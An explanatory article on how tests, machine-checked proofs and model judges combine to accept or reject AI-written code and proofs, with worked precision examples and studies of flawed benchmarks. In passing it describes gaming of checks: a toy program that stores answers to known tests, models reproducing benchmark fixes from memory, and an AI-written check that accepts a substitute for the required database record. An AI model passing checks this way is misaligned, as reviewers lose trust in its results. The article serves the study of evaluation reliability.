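# How tests, proofs and model judges combine in one acceptance decision for AI outputs

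## What it means to accept or reject an AI output

AI systems write more programs, software repairs and proofs than people have time to read, and someone has to decide which of them to use. For code and mathematics, automatic procedures now make much of that decision. A computer runs the program on test inputs, a proof checker checks each step of a formal proof, or a second AI model evaluates the work. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of database queries written by language models, describes the practical aim as an automated first line of acceptance, so that people review only the minority of cases that need them.

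A *candidate* is one output being considered for acceptance, such as a program, a patch (a change to existing code), a proof or an answer. The *generator* is the model or agent that produces candidates. A *check* is any procedure that returns a verdict or a score on a candidate; many papers call this a "verifier". The *requirement* is what the user wants, usually stated incompletely and in ordinary language. An *acceptance rule* turns the results of one or more checks into a decision to accept the candidate, reject it or refer it to a person.

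The decision to accept an AI output is separate from a check's verdict, though the two are easy to confuse because the simplest acceptance rule copies the verdict of a single check. A check can also fail to return a verdict. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check the work of AI agents, separates a valid pass and a valid fail from "no valid decision", which covers a missing check, a time-out, a crash or garbled output. An acceptance rule has to specify what happens to the AI output in those cases.

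An output can also pass a check without meeting the requirement. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers in that field call a patch "plausible" if it passes a particular set of tests, and correct only if the patched program behaves as intended across everything it has to handle.

### Tests, proofs and model judges

A *test* runs the candidate on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one, which comes from a *test oracle*, such as a value someone wrote down or the output of a trusted program. A set of tests accepts a candidate if every comparison succeeds.

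A *machine-checked proof* is a formal argument in which a proof checker, such as Lean, has confirmed every step. It can show that a theorem follows from its premises or that a program meets its *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. The proof establishes the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that this statement may not express the intended problem.

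A *model judge* is a language model that receives the task and the candidate and returns a verdict or a score. In the experiments in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the judge writes out its reasoning before ending with "correct" or "incorrect".

### Where these decisions happen

A benchmark score is based on the number of outputs accepted under a particular rule. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, a model receives a description of a problem and a copy of the code, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes the tests for that problem. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing where they came from. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's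 code.) The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged. Part of the gap comes from bugs that the tests missed, and part from requirements that the tests don't check, such as style. The patches came from models of 2024 and 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

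Benchmarks also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed in a human-screened version of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. METR's maintainers, by contrast, reviewed rejected patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Both results can be right, because OpenAI examined problems that models kept failing, where bad tests are concentrated. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of those tasks have tests that require details the task never mentions, while others have tests that barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete patch passes.

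Acceptance also happens inside AI systems, when a generator makes many attempts at one problem and a check picks which one to submit. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) treats a check as a function that scores each response, and the system submits the response with the highest score. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how often the pool contains a correct response and how often the system submits one. This gap can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a small Llama model eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but the accuracy of submitting its most frequent answer stayed at only about 43%.

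In training, accepting an output means rewarding it. Gupta and Joshi survey reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model produces several responses to a prompt and a check scores each one 1 or 0. Training then makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely, so a wrong verdict can also affect the model's later responses.

For working software, accepting a candidate means merging it into the shared code. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's own model writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Several AI reviewers look at each change, and some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that this Anthropic team's stated goal is to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that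 the team later has to undo). It is harder to say how common such arrangements are. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, described by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, but the survey's sponsor sells AI code review.

The web-hosting company Vercel describes its acceptance rule in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A language model reads each proposed change and labels it high or low risk. A person reviews high-risk changes, any change that touches 100 or more files, and any change for which the model fails to return a valid answer. The rest are approved automatically. The label reflects how much damage a mistake could do, not whether the change contains one. Of 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review, Vercel reverted none; of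 513 that people did review, it reverted two. This is decent evidence that the reviews were adding little, though a mistake leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and thinks it worth undoing.

In mathematics, accepting an output means releasing a result as proved. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give Lean as their example of a perfect check, but note that it can't check every proof. Even when it can, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced theorem. Human readers or model judges check proofs written in ordinary prose.

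### Error rates and precision

Two numbers describe how a check errs. The *true accept rate*, T, is the share of correct candidates that it accepts. The *false accept rate*, F, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Papers often call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A *false reject* is a correct candidate that the check rejects, so the share of correct candidates that are false rejects is 1 − T.

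Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are correct, and a set of tests has T = 0.95 and F = 0.20.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 285 | 140 | 425 |
| Tests reject | 15 | 560 | 575 |
| All candidates | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The tests accept 285 correct candidates and 140 wrong ones. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 285 out of 425, or 67.1%. If p is the share of correct candidates before checking, then

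precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Someone who receives an accepted program wants to know the precision, which can differ greatly from T. These tests recognise 95% of correct programs, but a third of the programs they accept are wrong. Lu and colleagues show that precision also limits a system that keeps sampling until its check accepts an answer. With enough attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the precision but goes no higher. They measure a check's value by subtracting the generator's own accuracy from that limit, which gives a gain of 37.1 percentage points in the example.

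The formula is easier to interpret in odds. Before the tests, the odds that a candidate is correct are 300 to 700. Acceptance multiplies those odds by T/F, here 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, giving about 2 to 1. A high T therefore raises the odds little if F is also high. In Iyengar's study, a model judge drawn at random from a group of eight accepted, on average, 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its T is close to that of the tests, but its T/F is only 1.8. At those rates, it would accept about 279 correct and 355 wrong candidates from the same thousand, a precision of 44%.

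The other influence is p. With T and F fixed at 0.95 and 0.20, precision falls steeply as correct candidates become rarer:

| Correct among 1,000 | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 100 | 82.6% |
| 300 | 285 | 140 | 67.1% |
| 100 | 95 | 180 | 34.5% |
| 20 | 19 | 196 | 8.8% |

The check is as good in the last row as in the first, but the last row has so many wrong candidates that a fifth of them outnumber all the correct ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) found the same effect in language models that look for bad citations in scientific papers. Bad citations are the rare items there, so a flag corresponds to an acceptance here. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of the flags from GPT-5.1 are right. Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches 9.3% although it catches fewer bad citations, because it raises far fewer false alarms.

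The table holds T and F fixed while p changes, but in practice they change too. Iyengar compared 17 generators on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, using the original tests as the check and a larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, so the better generator had both a higher p and a higher F. The formula still holds, but an error rate measured on one generator's candidates may be badly off for another's.

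False rejects need separate attention because precision does not measure them. In the worked example, only 15 of the 575 rejected candidates, or 2.6%, are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic answer checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of these errors came from differences of language, format or notation. For example, a checker that compares text may fail to match "0.5" with "1/2". A false reject does more harm when there is no other attempt. Iyengar found that when a coding agent had only one try at each problem, filtering its patches through a model judge lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

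### What a check can see

Each check uses only part of the evidence about a candidate. Tests show how a program behaves on the inputs somebody chose. A model judge gets the evidence its designers give it, and their choices differ considerably. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the judge receives a program and can write and run its own tests, but it has no access to the official tests or the reference solution. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), the judge has to pick the better of two programs from test results alone, without seeing the code.

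Two candidates are *indistinguishable* to a check if it gets the same evidence from both. The check must then return the same verdict on both. (A model judge's verdict may vary from call to call, but the judge is equally likely to accept either candidate.) If one candidate is correct and the other wrong, accepting both produces a false accept and rejecting both produces a false reject, however carefully the check examines that evidence.

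*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checks for the work of AI agents, provides a real example from a banking task. The agent has to verify a customer's identity, and the bank's database has to record that it did. One candidate run has the right conversation but lacks the database record, so the official verdict is a fail. A general-purpose coding agent wrote a check that accepted either the record or a conversation in which the agent asked for the customer's date of birth and the date appeared, so the candidate passed. The check from *Veritas* accepted only the record, and the candidate failed. The first check could have required the database record, but it accepted the conversation as a substitute, so it passed any run with such a conversation, whether or not the record existed.

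### A small task

The requirement in this small example is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and five programs attempt it. The first set of tests has three inputs with their expected results: [5, 3, 7] → 7, [1, 2] → 2 and [4] → 4.

| Program | What it returns | [5, 3, 7] | [1, 2] | [4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The largest number (correct) | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| P2 | The sum of the absolute values | 15 | 3 | 4 |
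| P3 | The last element | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| P4 | A stored answer if the list is one of the known tests, otherwise 0 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| P5 | The largest number (correct), in time that grows with the square of the list's length | 7 | 2 | 4 |

P1, P3, P4 and P5 pass all three tests. P2 fails the first two.

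## What passing a set of tests shows

In the first test from the small task, the tester picks the input [5, 3, 7] and the computer runs P1 on it. P1 returns 7, which matches the oracle's value, so the verdict is a pass.

The verdict covers only what the comparison covers. These tests compare returned values, so P5 passes however slowly it runs.

### Hand-picked inputs

Passing the three tests shows that P3 returns the right answer for those three inputs. It shows nothing about [9, 2], for which P3 returns 2. To conclude more, someone needs a reason to think that the program treats other lists the same way. A programmer can find such a reason in P1's code but not in its test results.

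Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that for any input the tests leave out, there is a program that is wrong on that input and correct on every other. A single 64-bit integer has about 18 billion billion possible values, so in practice tests always leave inputs out.

Hand-picked tests are still useful, because a good tester chooses inputs on which mistakes are likely. Adding [9, 2] → 9 to the small task rejects both P3 and P4. But hand-picked tests depend on the tester's foresight. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, points out that if the developer and the model both miss an edge case, such as an integer overflow, the tests pass and the code stays broken. Experts miss edge cases too. Amrollahi and colleagues cite the binary search in Java's standard library, which found the midpoint of a range by adding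 two positions. For very large arrays the sum overflowed, and the bug survived for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough array.

### Random inputs and the 3/n bound

Random tests can support a broader claim, about the program's *failure rate* x: the share of inputs in real use for which it gives a wrong result. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from real use and the program passes on all of them. A program with failure rate x passes one such test with probability 1 − x, so it passes all n with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely an unbroken run of passes becomes. The test rules out, at 95% confidence, every failure rate for which the run had a probability of 5% or less:

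(1 − x)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − x) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so n passes rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. After 300 passes, the bound is about 1%. As a check, a program that fails on exactly 1% of inputs would pass 300 random tests 4.9% of the time.

The 95% describes the method, which clears a program whose failure rate is above the bound at most one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this particular program's failure rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how good such programs tend to be before testing, just as precision depends on p.

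*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real use of this calculation. A utility company wanted to show that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it was needed. At 99% confidence, this takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible gives 4,602.

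They also ask what should happen if the software fails during the test and the developers fix the bug. Repeating the same test would be too lenient, because even software that nobody fixed would eventually pass by luck if the test were repeated often enough. Their rule counts the earlier failure as evidence, so the repaired software needs 6,634 passes in a row if the failure came on the first run, or 5,635 if it came on the 1,000th. The problem is worse when a coding agent revises its program until the tests pass, because it usually reruns the same inputs, which are no longer a fresh sample.

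The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability to be shown, which eventually makes testing impractical. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

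### What breaks the bound

Test inputs may not come from real use. If a tester draws lists for the small task from a log that happens to be in ascending order, P3 passes every test, whether there are 300 or 3 million. On lists of five different numbers in random order, it would fail 80% of the time. The reactor test relied on a simulator that both sides accepted as representative. A newly generated program often has no record of use to draw inputs from.

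The inputs may also depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run without failures may just reflect a series of easy inputs. Three hundred lists from the same customer could provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones.

The bound on the failure rate still holds for bugs that only rare inputs trigger, but it may not be low enough. Amrollahi and colleagues calculate that a bug affecting 1 input in 10,000 goes undetected in 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. Passing all 1,000 tests only limits the failure rate to about 0.3%, well above this bug's rate of 0.01%. Yet in a system that handles a million payments a day, the bug would spoil about a hundred of them.

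The failure rate is an average over ordinary use, so it stops being useful when there is an adversary. An attacker who finds one input that breaks the program can send that input every time. In a sense, the program's author can also be an adversary. The calculation assumes that whoever or whatever wrote the program could not tailor it to the inputs in the sample, but P4 contains the answers to the known tests, so its passes are no evidence of how it handles other lists.

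Finally, the oracle may be wrong. The bound applies to how often the program disagrees with the oracle, which equals the program's failure rate only if the oracle is right.

### The oracle problem

For a list of three numbers, anyone can see which is largest. For a program that calculates the load on a bridge, finding the right result independently may take as much work as writing the program. Researchers call the difficulty of getting a reliable way to judge an output the *oracle problem*. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, review 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one, and classify the oracles by what someone would point to in defending a verdict. They distinguish seven sources:

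| Source of the verdict | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| A description of the intended behaviour | The program agrees with the description on this input |
| The current code or its existing tests | The behaviour matches what the code already did, bugs included |
| An earlier version | The behaviour has not changed since that version |
| A separate implementation | Two programs agree, though they may share a mistake |
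| Criteria from a person | The output satisfies that person's criteria |
| A language model's own knowledge | The output matches what the model expects |
| Crashes or malformed output | The program ran and returned something well-formed |

Just over half of the studies reach a verdict without any specification. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how much anyone should trust the verdict, but their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure error rates for the seven sources.

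When a language model writes an incorrect test, the mistake is most often in the expected output. For *Nexus* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from task descriptions and examined the incorrect ones by hand. On HumanEval, 88.9% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and the other 11.1% had a wrong input. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, and these figures don't measure how often its tests were wrong. The pattern is plausible for better models too, because writing a valid input is much easier than working out the correct output.

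A test with a wrong expected result can reject a correct program or accept a faulty one. Suppose someone runs P3 on [9, 2], sees it return 2, and records [9, 2] → 2 as a test. P3 now passes and P1 fails. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that test-writing tools are usually evaluated on whether their tests pass and whether those tests run the changed code, which rewards this mistake.

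Testers can sometimes find bugs by comparing two runs, without knowing the correct answer to either. Reversing a list doesn't change its largest number, so a correct program must return the same result for [5, 3, 7] and [7, 3, 5]. P3 returns 7 and then 5, which reveals a bug. P2 returns 15 both times, so it passes even though 15 is wrong.

### Hidden tests, property-based tests and fuzzing

*Hidden tests* are tests that the generator can't see while it works. A program like P4 fails them because it needs to know the inputs in advance. SWE-bench uses two sets of hidden tests for each problem. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the original code and should still pass after the change, so they catch patches that break something else. Hiding tests doesn't make them more thorough, so they still miss whatever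 their writer didn't think of.

Hidden tests don't necessarily stay hidden, either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reports the audit mentioned earlier, also describes a search for signs that models had seen the benchmark's problems in training. The problems come from public software projects, and for some of them, every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. The tests for one problem from Django, a framework for building websites, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of Django introduced it. Passing a hidden test in this way is partly evidence of what the model remembers about Django.

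A *property-based test* checks a condition that must hold for every valid input, instead of comparing outputs with a list of expected results. It has two parts, a routine that produces inputs and an oracle that checks the condition on each one (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

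A program can pass every test of a condition and still be wrong if the condition only partly defines the correct result. For example, no element of a list exceeds its largest number. P2's output meets this condition on every list, because the sum of the absolute values is never smaller than the largest element. The largest number must also appear in the list, and P3's output always meets that condition. Only the two conditions together define the largest number. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example of a sorting program that drops some elements but passes any test that checks only whether the output is in order.

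The 3% bound from a hundred passes in Hypothesis also applies only to the inputs that the routine produces, not to real use, where the mix of inputs may be very different. The method adds variety, including inputs that no tester would have thought to write down.

In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared property-based tests with hand-picked examples on 16 problems from the HumanEval benchmark, each with a bug in its reference solution. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test and removed the defective ones. Each kind found 11 of the bugs, and together they found 13. Sixteen problems are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that they complement each other.

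*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many random or semi-random inputs and watching for abnormal behaviour, usually a crash. It needs almost no oracle, so it can run for days without anyone working out the right answers, but it misses a program that returns a wrong answer without crashing. Naziri and colleagues compared fuzzers with property-based tests written by an AI agent. On two C compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes, the fuzzer GrayC found 4 and the agent's tests found 4, with no overlap. Most of the bugs that the agent's tests found across ten programs were wrong results, which a fuzzer looking for crashes would have missed. The programs' maintainers had confirmed 65 of the 136 reports that did not duplicate someone else's and rejected 3, and the rest were still awaiting an answer.

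Applied to the four flawed or slow programs in the small task, these checks give quite different verdicts:

| Check | P2 (sum of absolute values) | P3 (last element) | P4 (stored answers) | P5 (correct but slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test, [9, 2] → 9 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Random lists: no element exceeds the result | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Random lists: the result is in the list | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |
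| Random lists: reversal leaves the result unchanged | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Random lists: no crash | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A very long list: finishes within a strict time limit | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The last row raises a separate problem because the requirement for the small task doesn't mention a time limit. A test that imposes one can reject a program that does everything the user asked for.

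### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's audit found many tests of this sort. It covered 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every issue they raised. The 59.4% of problems with serious flaws, in the tests or in the description, divide as follows:

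- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details of one particular implementation. For a problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem under any other name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One problem in the mathematics library SymPy comes from a change that fixed three separate issues. The description covers one of them and the tests cover all three.
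- The other 5.1% had assorted flaws.

OpenAI audited only problems that models kept failing, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, but it does give a minimum. Even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound, about 82 of the 500 are flawed, or 16%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, had earlier described the error rate as relatively low. A 16% error rate matters little when models score 30%, but the best score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, and at that level flawed problems could account for most of the remaining failures.

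A model can pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI takes as a sign of contamination. OpenAI also reports that the best models pass 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro even though about 30% are broken, so at least a tenth of all the tasks must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little, which the engineers who reviewed the benchmark chose as the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks.

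### What the tests leave out

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect, and another in which 12.75% of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent were incorrect but passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds tests that reject 19.8% of previously passing patches. These studies all concern whether the code behaves correctly, while METR's study of merge decisions used a broader standard, whether the people responsible for a project would accept the patch.

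The four maintainers in METR's study work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Five models wrote the patches, which addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR counted patches that had failed the tests as rejected.

To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate of the 47 human-written patches. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, maintainer acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

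The maintainers rejected patches mainly for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code or having poor code quality. Better tests would do little about code quality, but some of the rejected patches needed more than finishing touches. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

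Maintainers' judgment seems to be an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68% of the patches that the projects had already merged. They rated these patches about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement seems to concern small remaining flaws, where taste plays a part. The 68% baseline is also imprecise, because it comes from only 47 patches. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

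The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. Maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and the problems were old enough that the maintainers might have recognised the human patches. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because maintainers would normally ask a contributor to add them.

METR expects that standards may shift as AI agents write and review more code, and there are signs that they have. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine whose backlog of proposed changes grew from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, explains that the project's reviewers used to owe every contributor a careful review and now try to match their effort to the author's. A merge decision made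 under this pressure depends partly on the queue and on who sent the patch. Lamb also still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Such code would pass a test written for the same mistaken purpose.

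## What a machine-checked proof shows

Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every input at once, because it is an argument about the program's code.

Proving a program correct requires a specification that defines "correct", usually in two parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs the program must handle, and the *postcondition* describes what must be true of the result. In the small task, the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition can combine two conditions from the property-based tests, that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it.

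Suppose P1 stores the first element, then reads the rest of the list and replaces the stored number whenever it reaches a larger one. The proof can use a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that the stored number is one of the elements read so far and none of those elements exceeds it. The proof then divides into smaller claims, called *proof obligations*:

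- The list has a first element to store. This follows from the precondition.
- The invariant is true before the loop starts, when the program has read only the first element.
- If the invariant is true before a step of the loop, it is true afterwards. A new element that exceeds the stored number replaces it, and any other element leaves it the largest so far.
- The loop ends, because each step leaves one fewer element to read.
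- At the end the program has read the whole list, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

None of these claims depends on a particular list, so together they cover lists of every length. P2, P3 and P4 have no such proof, because each returns a wrong result for some list. P5 has one, because the postcondition doesn't restrict running time.

In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer or an AI model writes the precondition, postcondition and invariant next to the code. Dafny works out the proof obligations and sends them to Z3, an automatic solver. Lean and Rocq instead need a complete proof, which a small program called the *kernel* checks step by step. The kernel rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter how an AI model found the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

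A proof accepted by the checker guarantees that, for every input that meets the precondition, the model of the program satisfies the specification. The model is a mathematical description of how the program behaves. If its integers have no size limit, someone could prove that the faulty Java binary search is correct, but with Java's 32-bit integers, the overflow makes the proof fail.

If nobody finds a proof, the program may be wrong, or it may be correct but hard to prove.

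### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that the guarantee relies on without proof. Each part of it can be wrong:

- The specification may omit part of the requirement. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. They proved that its kernel doesn't crash, but not that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't read another's data.
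- The precondition may exclude an input that occurs in practice. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about them. One function calculates the length of a range of numbers. Every proof about it assumes that the step between the numbers isn't zero, so a call with a step of zero has no guarantee.
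- The model of the program may differ from the program. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of some balance checks for the Monad blockchain. Its developers proved only later that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. Andrews and Zhang compared each Lean copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, so the link between their proofs and Python still depends on tests.
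- The model of the machine may be wrong. The xv6 researchers found a bug in the formal model of the RISC-V processor that they relied on, and another in the software that translates such models into Lean.
- The compiler may have bugs, and so may the runtime, the supporting code that a program uses while it runs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.
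- The proof checker may accept a false statement, especially if someone bypasses the kernel to save time. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) relies on compiled code whose results Lean accepts without a kernel check. Lean also doesn't check that this code matches the current definitions. In a toy example with an outdated library, the researchers got Lean to accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows.
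- The proof may assume something that it should have proved. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for Lean, warns that a file can add its own axioms or redefine notation, and so compile without proving the intended statement. Its proof-checking tool rejects any axiom outside a list of three standard ones.

Mathematicians face the last two problems when an AI system produces a claimed proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which concerns a result in quantum complexity theory, shows one way to handle them. Anyone can rebuild the proof and confirm that the kernel accepts it with only the three standard axioms. A second procedure separately regenerates the target statement, confirms that it matches the certified version byte for byte, and checks that the proof establishes that statement. People still have to judge the statement and the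 definitions it uses.

Tests can also check parts of the trusted base. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and has itself been formally verified. Its developers gave it about 64 million altered proof certificates, partly to see whether the compiled C code behaves as their model of C predicts. It never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same testing exposed five listed bugs in an existing, unverified checker. This suggests that the proof prevented real bugs, at least of the kinds that such testing can find.

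### What "verified" can mean

The specification changes with every task, so it is the part of the trusted base that needs the most repeated attention. If a language model writes it, the checker may accept a proof that establishes very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" percentage merges three separate questions:

- Does the verifier accept the proof?
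- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture the requirement?

They illustrate the difference with two programs that should return the largest number in a list. In the first, the specification defines the largest number correctly, but the program has no postcondition that refers to this definition, so Dafny has no claim about the result to prove and accepts the program. In the second, the postcondition refers to the definition, but the definition allows any non-negative number, so Dafny accepts a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

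To measure how often proofs refer to a specification, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, which then translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
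| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 1.9% doesn't measure the share of meaningful proofs. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a proof can be meaningful even if the reference is missing. For example, a program that doubles a number x might have the postcondition "the result equals 2x". This fully specifies the result, but it fails their check because it doesn't name a separate definition. A postcondition can also pass the check and establish nothing, if the definition it refers to is satisfied by every possible result.

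On HumanEval, 94.7% of accepted programs had no postcondition at all. For those programs, Dafny proved facts such as termination, but no general claim about the result. The prompt included examples with expected outputs, but Dafny assumes these are correct during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of acceptance as a measure of correctness, not the system, which followed the examples in its prompt.

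Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval attempts, but only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed an extended set of tests. At least 355 of the accepted programs, more than a fifth, therefore failed those tests.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system of their own, which requires every verified component to have a postcondition that refers to the specification. They used it to write programs in Rust and ran hidden tests on those in which every component had a proof:

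| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

If the hidden tests are right, the precision of this check is about 89% on the first benchmark and 85% on the second. The failures could come from a weak specification, the translation into Rust, or the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures had each cause.

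The programs that passed provide more direct evidence of weak specifications. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that also passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed further checks of their specifications, including whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs. Many working programs had therefore been proved against specifications weaker than the requirement. All these results come from one model, and the prompt probably explains much of the gap on the Python benchmarks, so other systems could have very different rates.

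### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Developers can avoid some of these problems by basing the specification on a check that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that did this for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used software.

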